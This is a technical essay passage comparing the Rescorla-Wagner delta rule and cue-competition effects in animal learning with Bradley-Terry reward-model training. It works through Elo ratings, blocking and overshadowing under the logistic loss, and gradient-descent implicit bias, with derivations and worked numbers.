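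One of its wrong predictions is that a cue signaling the absence of food will lose this inhibition if it repeatedly appears alone without food. Suppose food follows a light alone but never follows the light and a tone together. The light's value ends at 1 and the tone's at −1, so together they predict 0. If the tone then appears alone without food, the prediction is −1 and the outcome is 0, so the error is +1. Repeated trials should therefore bring the tone back to zero. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, for a textbook on learning, lists this loss of inhibition as a wrong prediction. It also lists the slow learning about familiar cues mentioned earlier.

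Competition doesn't always appear where the delta rule predicts it. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing weakened with extended training, longer cues or less time between trials. The result with extended training contradicts the rule, which predicts that overshadowing grows with training and then levels off.

Blocking has other possible explanations. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish theories in which a predicted outcome loses its power to produce learning, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, from theories in which the cue loses its effectiveness. The comparator hypothesis gives prediction error no central role in learning. On this view, the animal learns that the second cue goes with shock, but at the test that cue also brings the first one to mind, and the first cue's stronger link to shock suppresses the response. Weakening the first cue's link to shock after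 the joint training should then restore the response. Kamin tried this and the block remained, as the delta rule predicts, because the rule doesn't change the strength of an absent cue. Some later experiments have also found that the block remained, while others have found that the response returned.

### Failures to replicate blocking

The experimental evidence for blocking is also less secure than textbooks suggest. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported fifteen experiments on mice and rats, none of which produced reliable blocking. These were nearly all the animal studies of blocking that co-author Tom Beckers had run or supervised since 2004. Two earlier studies, whose details had been lost, had also failed. Fourteen of the fifteen experiments closely followed published procedures, and the last was an exact replication with a large sample.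 In the seven experiments with records from the training phase, responses to the first cue had levelled off before the second cue appeared, so the usual condition for blocking seemed to hold.

They suspect that journals have published successes more readily than failures, and that some of the published successes used poor control groups. Kamin's main control group had no training before the joint trials, so it received fewer shocks than the blocked group, and rats that have had more shocks may be more used to them. Maes and colleagues gave their control animals the same number of early trials with a different cue. The criticism of Kamin's main control group is fair, but he also had a group that received the same trials as the blocked group in the opposite order. That group's ratio was 0.25, against 0.45 for the blocked rats, so the number of shocks can't explain the whole effect.

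Maes and colleagues do not deny that blocking exists. When they combined the fifteen failures with eleven blocking effects that members of the same team had found in earlier experiments, the evidence favoured a real effect by more than 100 to 1.

Soto replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, the two cues came through the same sense, such as two sounds. According to several recent models, animals tend to treat similar cues as a single combined stimulus, so what they know about A carries over less well to A and X together, and blocking shrinks. In three more experiments, even the control animals hardly responded to the second cue, leaving no room for blocking to lower the response. The other two failures, both in mice, could be due to chance or to a tone so noticeable that a light couldn't block it. Soto also pointed out that the case for a shared error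 rests on overshadowing, Rescorla's contingency experiments and overexpectation as well as blocking.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that many published experiments had found blocking with cues from the same sense. The models Soto cited predict no blocking only if the animals merge the cues almost completely, and they don't predict when that will happen. The researchers also calculated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, which put the chance of ten misses below 0.01%. But they took the size of the effect from published studies. If journals favour successes, as they suspect, published effects are too large and the true chance of missing blocking was higher. The ten failures are therefore better evidence that the literature exaggerates blocking than that these animals didn't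 show it at all.

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objected to the methods of the fifteen experiments, including their use of only one type of control group and of several test trials. Kamin reported only the first test trial, whereas the mouse experiments averaged four, and each trial without shock weakens the response. Averaging is probably a minor problem, because Kamin noted that including all four trials would not have changed any conclusion.

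Evidence from other species is mixed too. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, crickets that had learned to associate a visual pattern with a reward gained no significant preference for an odour that the experimenters then added, whereas crickets that had received the pattern and the reward separately did. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* found blocking in 200 people who judged which cues led to an allergy, but the effect was only 0.15 standard deviations. A study of a few dozen people would usually miss an effect that small. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking in adults who learned to navigate a virtual pool by visual landmarks.

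## The Bradley-Terry update as a delta rule on differences

Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes a reward model's weights by an error times an input, as the delta rule does, but the input is the difference between two answers' features. The model is trained to predict which of the two answers a rater will choose, whereas an animal in a conditioning trial expects some amount of food and then finds out how much it gets.

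### Deriving the update

Take a linear reward and two answers to the same prompt, with features φ₁ and φ₂. The gap between their scores is

z = w·φ₁ − w·φ₂ = w·Δφ,

and the model's probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is σ(z). Let p be the label. It is 1 if the rater chose answer 1 and 0 if the rater chose answer 2. If several raters judged the pair, p is the share who preferred answer 1. The loss has one term for each choice:

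L = −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(z)).

With p = 1 only the first term remains, which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so log σ(z) has slope 1 − σ(z), and log(1 − σ(z)) has slope −σ(z). Therefore

dL/dz = −p(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p)σ(z) = σ(z) − p.

Raising w_i a little raises z by Δφ_i times as much, which gives

∂L/∂w_i = −(p − σ(w·Δφ)) Δφ_i.

A step of size η against this slope is

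Δw = η (p − σ(w·Δφ)) Δφ.

Swapping the two answers doesn't change the update, because it reverses the sign of both the error and the feature difference, so their product stays the same.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 on correctness and 0.2 on length, and the correct answer is 100 words longer than the wrong one. Both features then differ by 1, the score gap is 0.7, and the model predicts that a rater will choose the correct answer with probability 0.668. If the rater does, the error is 0.332. With η = 0.1, each weight rises by 0.033, to 0.533 and 0.233, and the probability rises to 0.683. If instead ten raters judge the pair and only six choose the correct answer, the error is 0.6 − 0.668 = −0.068, so both weights fall by 0.007 even though most raters chose the correct answer.

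### Comparison with the conditioning rule

| | Delta rule | Bradley-Terry update |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x | Δφ |
| Prediction | w·x | σ(w·Δφ) |
| Target | y | p |
| Error | y − w·x | p − σ(w·Δφ) |
| Learning rate | η | η |
| Weight change | η (y − w·x) x | η (p − σ(w·Δφ)) Δφ |

The two rules match because both losses belong to a family that Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, write as −yz + ψ(z), where y is the target and z is the weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is always (ψ′(z) − y) times the input, where ψ′(z) is the prediction. Setting ψ(z) = ½z² gives squared error, apart from a constant, and the prediction is z. Setting ψ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) gives the logistic loss, and the prediction is σ(z).

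The Bradley-Terry update differs from the conditioning rule in three ways: its input is a difference, its prediction passes through a logistic function, and that prediction can never reach the target set by a unanimous label.

Because the input is a difference, it can be negative. If the rejected answer flatters the user and the chosen one doesn't, flattery has an input of −1 and its weight falls. If both answers have a feature to the same degree, its input is 0 and its weight doesn't change. Larger differences also produce faster learning. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, salience and learning rate combine as α_i β, and the corresponding quantity here is η(Δφ_i)². A length gap of 300 words therefore has nine times the salience of a gap of 100 words, whereas a tone has the same salience whenever it sounds.

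Gluck and Bower applied the logistic function only after learning, whereas the Bradley-Terry update includes it in the error that trains the weights. The table compares the two rules' errors when the target is 1.

| Weighted sum | Delta rule error | Bradley-Terry error |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.05 |

At a score difference of 0.7, the two errors are almost equal. Above 1, the delta rule lowers the prediction because the prediction overshoots the target, whereas the Bradley-Terry update keeps raising it. The Bradley-Terry error is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores, and it approaches 1 when the model confidently prefers the rejected answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore isn't quite right in stating that the gradient is largest when the scores are similar.

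A prediction of exactly 1 would need an infinite score gap. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) points out that for a dataset with a single comparison, minimizing the loss means making the gap larger. When raters disagree, the required gap is finite. If 80% of them prefer answer 1, the error is zero at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects replace the raters' votes with the majority's choice, which changes the target probability from 0.8 to 1.

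Some methods set a finite target on purpose. Zhao describes IPO, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In simplified form, its loss is the squared distance between a score gap and a chosen margin m. For a linear reward, this loss would give Δw proportional to (m − w·Δφ)Δφ, which is Widrow and Hoff's original rule with the difference Δφ as its input.

### Why the loss uses a logarithm

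Someone who knew only the delta rule might try squared error on the predicted probability, L = ½(p − σ(z))². Its update is

Δw = η (p − σ(z)) σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) Δφ.

The extra factor σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic function. It is never more than 1/4 and almost vanishes when the model is confident, even if the model is wrong, so the weights would barely change after some of the worst mistakes. For example, if the chosen answer trails by five points, the error is 0.993 but the extra factor is 0.0066, so the weights move about 150 times less than they would under the log loss.

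The log loss doesn't have this problem because its slope with respect to the probability is (σ − p) / (σ(1 − σ)). Multiplying by the slope of the logistic function, σ(1 − σ), cancels the denominator and leaves only the error. This cancellation depends on the logistic function. Thurstone's older model of comparisons uses the cumulative normal curve instead. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the log loss then leaves the error multiplied by a factor that varies with the score gap, about 1.6 at a gap of zero and 3.3 at a gap of three.

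### Elo ratings

Chess players have long used the same update. In the rating system named after Arpad Elo, each player has one number, which goes up after a win and down after a loss. To write this as a Bradley-Terry update, give each player a feature that is 1 for that player and 0 for everyone else. When a plays b, the feature difference is +1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for all the others. The score gap is w_a − w_b, and the update becomes

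Δw_a = η (p − σ(w_a − w_b)), Δw_b = −Δw_a.

One player gains exactly what the other loses. A draw counts as p = 0.5. One unit of w equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, chess rating points. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives Elo's step sizes as 16 and 32, and a step of 32 corresponds to η = 0.18. With that step, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1500 gains only 11.5 points, because the stronger player's predicted chance of winning was already 64%. If the weaker player wins, that player gains 20.5 points.

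Elo's original update used the normal curve but left out Thurstone's extra factor, so it was not an exact gradient step. The now-standard logistic version is. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes it as taking a single step on the latest game, starting from the current ratings, instead of fitting all the games together. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A reward model trained in a single pass also depends on the order of its data, though batching reduces the effect.

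The main difference between Elo and a reward model is that Elo has a separate weight for every player, so a game between a and b doesn't change c's rating. A reward model uses the same weights for all answers. This lets it score an answer that no rater has seen, but training on a comparison of two answers also changes the scores of many others.

Animal psychologists have also used the Elo update. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, consider animals that learn a hidden order of seven pictures, A to G. In training, the animals see only neighbouring pairs and earn a reward for choosing the earlier picture. Choosing B is correct when it appears with C but wrong when it appears with A, so it is correct half the time, as is choosing D. A learner that tracks each picture's rate of reward therefore can't tell B from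 D. Yet when one monkey first saw untrained pairs such as B and D, its estimated accuracy was above chance on five of the six informative ones.

An Elo learner can solve this problem. In the first round, B's gain from beating C cancels its loss to A, so B and D stay level. But A's rating has risen, which makes its next win over B less surprising. B now loses less to A than it gains from C and moves ahead of D. In the learner that fails, each picture has its own prediction error. Jensen and colleagues describe that learner as Rescorla-Wagner-style, but it is closer to the contiguity rule than to the full model, which uses a shared error. They also found that no single model explained all the published results.

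*The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* (Yang and Maass, 2026) uses the same difference as the input, but its error is 1 if the higher item leads by less than a fixed margin and 0 otherwise. A pair that meets the margin therefore causes no further learning. In simulations with ten items, a single artificial neuron trained only on neighbouring pairs reached the correct order after about 94 updates on average.

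### When preferences don't fit the model

The update works on any set of comparisons, including ones that no set of scores could have produced. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what it then aims at. If a share p of raters prefer answer 1 and the model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

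Training can't change the first bracket, which depends only on how much the raters disagree. The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and grows as q moves further from p. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by altering artificial preferences so that they no longer fitted the Bradley-Terry form but still had the same closest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, training recovered that model's scores about equally well from the original and altered data. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data brings the scores closer to their target but can't remove the error caused by the model's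 form.

The closest model can rank answers in a surprising order. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) describes three answers, A, B and C, where A is truly the best and C the worst. Raters easily see that B is better than C but often miss A's advantages. The table shows one version of this example, in which all three pairs are equally common.

| Comparison | Raters' preference | Fitted probability |
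|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

A wins both of its contests, but the fitted scores put B first, at 1.11 against 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The remaining errors cancel out for each answer. For example, the model underestimates A against B by as much as it overestimates A against C. The same condition holds in least squares, where the average of error times input is zero for every feature.

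Halpern and colleagues explain the ranking in terms of voting. When every answer has its own free score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Here the Borda score is 0.60 for A and 0.64 for B. The result depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Without the comparisons of B with C, the model would fit perfectly, with A ahead of both by 0.4. Replacing each vote with the majority's choice would also put A first, but it would give the model three targets that it can't reach.

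Preferences can also be cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three moves the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair, although each pair has a certain winner. Real votes fit the model much better. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win each. Even if the cycles are real, the misfit amounts to only about 0.003 bits per comparison. However, these votes rank whole chatbots across many prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well the model fits preferences between answers to one prompt.

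A good fit doesn't guarantee that the score measures quality. Pukdee and colleagues prove that preferences always fit the Bradley-Terry form if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers to its frequency among rejected ones. Conversely, if preferences fit the form, two independent sources could have produced the same preferences, but the actual answers need not have come from such sources. If a developer takes all the chosen answers from a strong chatbot and all the rejected ones from a weak chatbot, the reward model learns to recognise the strong chatbot's writing, including habits unrelated to quality.

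Sharing weights between answers adds another source of error. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a linear reward can rank two answers in the opposite order to every rater. For example, suppose length is the only feature and three answers have 100, 200 and 1,100 words. All the raters like the longest best and the 200-word answer least. The preferred answer is therefore 1,000 words longer in one pair, 900 words longer in another and 100 words shorter in the third. The best-fitting weight on length is about 0.36 per hundred words, so the 200-word answer scores higher than the 100-word answer, even though every rater preferred the shorter one. No weight on length could rank all three pairs correctly, and the pairs with the largest differences have the most influence on the fit.

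## Which forms of cue competition survive under the logistic loss

Features compete under the Bradley-Terry loss because they share one prediction error, p − σ(w·Δφ), as cues do under the delta rule. The score gap w·Δφ adds up every feature on which the two answers differ, so what one feature gains depends on the weights of the others:

∂(Δw_i)/∂w_j = −η σ(1 − σ) Δφ_i Δφ_j.

For the delta rule, the corresponding expression is −η x_i x_j. The logistic loss adds the factor σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the answers have equal scores and only 0.018 when one leads by four points. If the chosen answer has that lead, the error is already close to zero, and more weight on another feature can hardly reduce it. The product Δφ_i Δφ_j can also be negative, for example when the chosen answer is correct but shorter. A larger weight on length then increases the error, so the weight on correctness grows more.

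Cue competition occurs at every training step, but how much remains after training depends on whether the raters agree and on which pairs the data still contain. Overshadowing lasts as long as the features always differ together. Blocking is permanent when raters disagree and fades extremely slowly when they are unanimous. Overexpectation occurs only when raters disagree.

These claims follow from solving the update for a linear reward under plain gradient descent, and the numbers below are calculations, not experimental results. The features are again correctness and length. In the first stage, the correct and wrong answers have the same length, so only correctness differs. In the second, the correct answer is also 100 words longer, so both features differ by 1. A model that learned about length first would be as slow to learn about correctness as this one is to learn about length, and that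 is the case developers should worry about.

### When raters disagree

Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 90% of the first-stage pairs. The average error is zero when σ(w) = 0.9, so the weight on correctness settles at log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. In the second stage, the correct answers are also longer, and raters still choose them 90% of the time. The model already predicts 90%, so the average error is zero and length gains no weight. Without the first stage, the two weights would have ended at 1.10 each.

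This is complete blocking, and further training does not remove it. Individual labels still move the weights, because each one produces an error of +0.1 or −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight on length fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Length gains weight if the longer correct answers win more often than earlier correct answers did. At a win rate of 95%, the score gap has to rise by 0.75 to 2.94, and the two features split the increase. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned about the light when the shock became stronger. If the data still include equal-length pairs with a 90% win rate, the weight on correctness stays at 2.20 and the weight on length rises by the full 0.75.

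Overexpectation also occurs. Suppose correctness reaches a weight of 2.20 in pairs of equal length, and length reaches the same weight in pairs of equal correctness. An answer that is both correct and longer then scores 4.39 higher than its alternative, and the model predicts that it will win 98.8% of the time. If it wins only 90% of the time, the average error is −0.088, and both weights fall until they add up to 2.20. Each ends at 1.10, so the predicted chance that a correct answer beats an incorrect one of equal length falls from 90% to 75%.

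The Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds, so two features that each produce a 90% win rate alone must produce a win rate of almost 99% together to keep their weights. If the better answer won 95% of the time with both features, more often than with either alone, each weight would still fall to 1.47, and the predicted win rate for correctness alone would drop to 81%. Real raters may well not combine the features additively, since a judge who already prefers an answer for being correct may care little that it's also longer.

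Keeping the single-feature pairs in the data reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If all three kinds of pair are equally common and each has a 90% win rate, both weights settle at 1.63. The model then predicts 84% for each feature alone and 96% for the two together, when all three should be 90%.

A third feature can end up with the wrong sign. Suppose correctness and length again start at 2.20 each, but the correct, longer answer is now also more polite and wins 90% of comparisons. The gap has to fall from 4.39 to 2.20, so each of the three weights loses 0.73. Politeness falls from zero to −0.73, although the more polite answer usually won. The delta rule predicts the same effect in animals, which psychologists call superblocking, but Dawson notes that there is little evidence of it in the animal literature.

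### When raters always agree

If the correct answer wins every comparison, the error is 1 − σ(s), where s is the sum of the two weights. It is always positive, so blocking can't be complete. To follow the weights over time, let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and treat the updates as continuous. In the second stage each weight grows at the rate 1/(1 + eˢ), so

ds/dt = 2 / (1 + eˢ).

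Multiplying both sides by 1 + eˢ and integrating gives

s + eˢ = 2t + C.

The constant C depends on the weights at the start of the second stage. If correctness starts with a weight of 4 and length with a weight of 0, C is 4 + e⁴, or 58.6. If both weights start at 0, C is 1. The table compares the weight length gains in the two cases.

| t | Length, no first stage | Length, correctness already at 4 | Ratio |
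|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.77 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 1.81 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 4.95 | 2.95 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.25 | 5.25 | 72% |

Blocking fades, but this takes far longer than the training that caused it. In the first stage, correctness reaches a weight of 4 at a t of about 58. When the second stage reaches a t of 10,000, more than 170 times as long, length still has only 60% of the weight it would have had without the first stage. Reaching 90% would take a t of about 10¹⁷. Reward models are usually trained on their data only once. A single pass over 8,000 pairs, one at a time with a learning rate of 0.01, gives a t of 80 and leaves length with 27% of the weight it would otherwise have.

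The ratio improves only because both weights keep growing. Every update adds the same amount to each, so the weight on correctness stays exactly 4 above the weight on length however long training lasts. Blocking therefore does not fade when measured on the unusual pair from the beginning, in which the correct answer has 200 words and the wrong one has 300. The score gap for that pair is the weight on correctness minus the weight on length, so the model gives the correct answer a 98% chance throughout the second stage. It would have given 50% without the first stage, or 2% if length had come first.

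At t = 10,000, the training loss is about 0.00005 with or without the first stage, and the two values differ by 0.3%. A developer who looked only at the loss, or at accuracy on similar pairs, would have no reason to suspect that one model relies on correctness much more than the other.

Overexpectation can't occur with unanimous labels. Even if correctness and length have each reached a weight of 4 separately, the predicted probability that an answer with both wins is still slightly below 1. This leaves a positive error of 0.0003, so both weights rise a little. Superblocking disappears for the same reason, since the weight of a feature that only winning answers have can never fall.

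Overshadowing survives under the logistic loss. When both features differ by 1 from the start of training, each feature's weight reaches 2.64 at t = 100, compared with 4.57 for a feature trained alone. At t = 10,000 the weights are 4.95 and 9.21, and their ratio approaches one half as training continues. If one feature differs by 2 and the other by 1, the first contributes four times as much to the score gap, as in the conditioning example with the light and the tone. More training increases both contributions but doesn't change their ratio.

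Developers therefore affect cue competition when they decide how to record votes. Halpern and colleagues report that many projects keep only the majority's choice. If 90% of raters agree on every pair, this turns permanent blocking into blocking that fades slowly, and it eliminates overexpectation. The model also loses any record of how strongly raters preferred the winner.

A model can also reach the unanimous case even when raters disagree. Two pairs that look alike in correctness and length will differ in hundreds of other ways, and a network with enough parameters can use those differences to rank every training pair as labeled. Whether that happens depends on the model and on how long it trains. The reward head in *OR Else* was far from this point, since it misranked about 40% of its training pairs.

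### When the first-stage pairs stay in the data

So far, the second stage has left out the equal-length pairs. If it includes them, the model can still learn about correctness separately from length, and length gains much less weight. With a 90% win rate for both kinds of pair, the only solution is a weight of 2.20 for correctness and 0 for length, whichever kind the model trained on first. With unanimous labels there is no finite solution, because a larger reward gap always gives a lower loss.

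Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go in that case. Their theorem covers logistic regression on separable data without a constant term. They also flip the sign of each input with a negative label, so that every label becomes positive. Subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's does exactly this, so the theorem applies directly to a linear reward. It says that after a long time the weights behave as

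w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every chosen answer a lead of at least 1:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·Δφ ≥ 1 for every pair.

The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The weights therefore keep growing while their proportions approach those of ŵ, the maximum-margin solution that a support vector machine also finds. This solution makes the smallest lead as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. The result holds from any starting weights if the learning rate is small enough.

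This happens because the logistic function has an exponential tail. Once the model ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin, the error on a pair with a lead of z is about e⁻ᶻ, so a pair with a lead of 10 has about 150 times the error of a pair with a lead of 15. The pairs with the smallest leads, called support vectors, therefore supply nearly all the remaining updates, and the weight vector ends up pointing along a combination of their feature differences.

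If only second-stage pairs remain, the two weights must add up to at least 1. The solution with the smallest norm is 0.5 for each, so length eventually gets an equal share whatever the model learned first. If the equal-length pairs stay, the weight on correctness must be at least 1 by itself. The smallest-norm solution is then 1 for correctness and 0 for length, so length gets no share.

Length still gains some weight along the way. Write a for the weight on correctness and b for the weight on length, and let the two kinds of pair be equally common. When a is large, correctness grows at a rate of about e⁻ᵃ(1 + e⁻ᵇ), because both kinds of pair add to it. Length grows at e⁻ᵃe⁻ᵇ. Dividing one by the other gives

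db/da = 1 / (1 + eᵇ),

and from a = 4 and b = 0 this leads to b + eᵇ = a − 3. The weight on length therefore grows like the logarithm of the weight on correctness, which itself grows like the logarithm of t. In the next table, t counts only the second-stage pairs, so length has the same number of chances to learn in both columns. Each cell gives correctness first and then length.

| t | Equal-length pairs removed | Equal-length pairs kept |
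|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 and 0 | 4.00 and 0 |
| 100 | 4.77 and 0.77 | 5.40 and 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 6.95 and 2.95 | 9.44 and 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.25 and 5.25 | 13.94 and 2.17 |

With the equal-length pairs kept, length's share of the total weight rises from 0 to about 14% and is still 13% at t = 10⁶. The share does go to zero in the limit, as in the theorem, but it would not fall to 4% until the weight on correctness reached 100, at a t of about 10⁴³. The limit is therefore a poor guide to what any real model will look like.

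The model can also keep a strong preference for a cue whose share is vanishing. At t = 1,000,000, the weight on length is 2.17, so the model picks the longer of two equally correct answers with probability 0.90, even though raters never expressed that preference in any pair that isolated it.

Soudry and colleagues call datasets like this one "degenerate". The pairs with longer answers have exactly the minimum lead, so they count as support vectors, but they contribute nothing to the limiting direction. If correctness differs by only 0.9 in those pairs, perhaps because the wrong answers are partly right, the limiting weights are 1 for correctness and 0.1 for length, and length makes up the missing 0.1. If correctness differs by 1.1, correctness alone puts those pairs above the minimum lead, and the weight on length levels off. A feature that arrives late gets a lasting share of the weight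 only to the extent that the earlier feature leaves the pairs where the later one differs with the smallest leads.

Soudry and colleagues also prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of 1/log t. They offer this slow convergence as one reason why it can help to continue training after a model classifies every training example correctly and the loss is tiny. In a reward model, the balance between features may therefore still be changing when the loss curve looks flat.

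### Why the starting weights matter

Under the theorem, the starting weights don't affect the limiting direction of the weights. This is consistent with the earlier example, where the weight on correctness always stays exactly 4 above the weight on length, because a fixed difference of 4 becomes negligible as both weights grow without end. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain how this differs from squared loss.

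Losses fall into two families. Squared loss belongs to the first, in which each example has a single finite best prediction. If many sets of weights fit all the examples perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. This is because each update adds multiples of the examples' inputs to the weights, so the weights can move only in directions spanned by those inputs, and only one perfect solution can be reached that way. Mini-batches and step size don't change this result, as long as training converges. The logistic loss with unanimous labels belongs to the second family, in which no finite prediction is best and only the direction of the weights has a limit.

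Under squared loss, blocking occurs because the delta rule converges to the solution nearest its starting weights. When the light already predicts the food by itself, that solution leaves the tone's weight at zero.

Bradley-Terry training on a 90% win rate behaves like squared loss in this respect because the gap that minimizes the loss is finite, so blocking was complete when raters disagreed. The limit on which directions the weights can move in applies to every case, including unanimous labels, and keeps the difference at 4.

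Blocking gradually disappears if the developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose decay removes λ times the weight per unit of t. The two features still receive the same error, so the difference between their weights shrinks as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.01 and unanimous labels, a difference of 4 falls to 1.5 at t = 100 and to 0.03 at t = 500, and both weights settle at 1.96. With a 90% win rate, both settle at 1.04.

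Weight decay may do very little in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it shrinks the difference by 1%. Adam and similar optimizers also change the limit, as Soudry and colleagues point out, so these results apply only approximately to AdamW.

### Kapatsinski and Dawson on when to stop

Psychologists and linguists independently reached some of these conclusions in work on models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. One example is *Learning fast while avoiding spurious excitement and overcoming cue competition requires setting unachievable goals* (Kapatsinski, 2023). The unachievable goals are the targets of 0 and 1, which a logistic prediction approaches but never reaches. Some error therefore always remains, so a cue that lost out at first can catch up with more training. The table of ratios above shows the same pattern.

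The original Rescorla-Wagner model has a fault called "spurious excitement", in which a cue gains an association with an outcome it has never accompanied. Suppose a word ending appears only in words that lack a certain meaning, alongside other cues that count strongly against that meaning. The sum of the cues can fall below zero. Because the target is zero, the error is then positive, and the ending becomes associated with the meaning. This is superblocking with the signs reversed. A logistic prediction can't go below zero, so the error stays negative and the ending only loses strength. Kapatsinski found no sign of spurious excitement in people either, in an artificial-language experiment.

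In reward models, this protection requires that the feature never appear in a chosen answer. When raters disagree, answers with a bad feature will sometimes win. If two features each lose 90% of their comparisons, both have weights of −2.20. If a third feature then joins them and answers with all three still lose 90% of the time, the third feature ends with a weight of +0.73.

Dawson had earlier trained a logistic unit, called an integration device, on the standard conditioning experiments and found strong blocking. The networks first learned to respond to cue A, with a target of 1, and not to respond when no cue was present. Then they were trained on A and B together. After this second stage, 25 networks had an average response of 0.10 to B alone, compared with 0.55 for 25 networks that had skipped the first stage. In a typical pair of networks, the weight on B was 0.09 after blocking and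 2.37 without it.

The first stage took 421 passes through the patterns on average and the second took one. Dawson stopped training as soon as the output was at least 0.9 for every target of 1 and at most 0.1 for every target of 0. A network that already responded to A passed this test at once when A and B appeared together, so B had no chance to gain weight. Kapatsinski, who trained for a fixed number of trials and found much less blocking, suggests that the stopping rule probably explains the disagreement.

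The calculations support this explanation. In a Bradley-Terry model, stopping training when the prediction reaches 0.9 leaves correctness with a weight of 2.20 and length with a weight of 0, the same weights that a 90% win rate produces. If training continues with unanimous labels, length starts to gain weight. Early stopping therefore preserves blocking, and Dawson and Kapatsinski can both be right about their own simulations.

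Dawson's learning rule includes an extra factor, σ(1 − σ), which comes from squared error on the predicted probability. With starting weights of 4 and 0, the weight on length would grow by only 0.03 by t = 100 under that rule, compared with 0.77 under the Bradley-Terry update. By t = 10,000, it would reach 0.66 under Dawson's rule and 2.95 under Bradley-Terry. Blocking therefore fades faster under the log loss than under squared error, but still slowly.

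Dawson's networks didn't show overexpectation, which Dawson attributes to the shape of the output function. If a certain total input turns the unit on, a larger one will too, so the response is already correct and the weights don't change. To check this, Dawson and a colleague replaced the logistic function with a bell-shaped one, whose output falls again when the input is too large. The new unit wrongly turned off when cues A and B came together. A little more training corrected its response to the pair but lowered its response to each cue alone below 0.5, which is overexpectation.

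The explanation is incomplete, because the ordinary delta rule's prediction, the plain sum, also rises steadily, yet the rule does produce overexpectation. Overexpectation depends on whether the prediction can exceed the target. A logistic unit's prediction can't exceed a target of 1, but it can exceed a target of 0.9, as in the example with disagreeing raters, where both weights fell.

The logistic unit also avoided the Rescorla-Wagner model's mistaken prediction that an inhibitory cue loses its inhibition when presented alone without food. In Dawson's simulation, the cue's weight was −4.80 before these presentations and −4.81 after them, because the unit's output was already close to its target of 0 and could not fall below it. Reward models lack this advantage because a comparison has no equivalent of "no food". When raters have no preference between two answers, the target is 0.5, and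 repeated training on such pairs brings a negative weight back to zero.

### Gradient starvation in deep networks

All of these results concern fixed features. A deep network also builds its features during training, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a form of competition that can stop it from building some of them. If the network quickly learns one feature that is enough to classify an example, the error on that example almost disappears, leaving little gradient for learning the example's other features.

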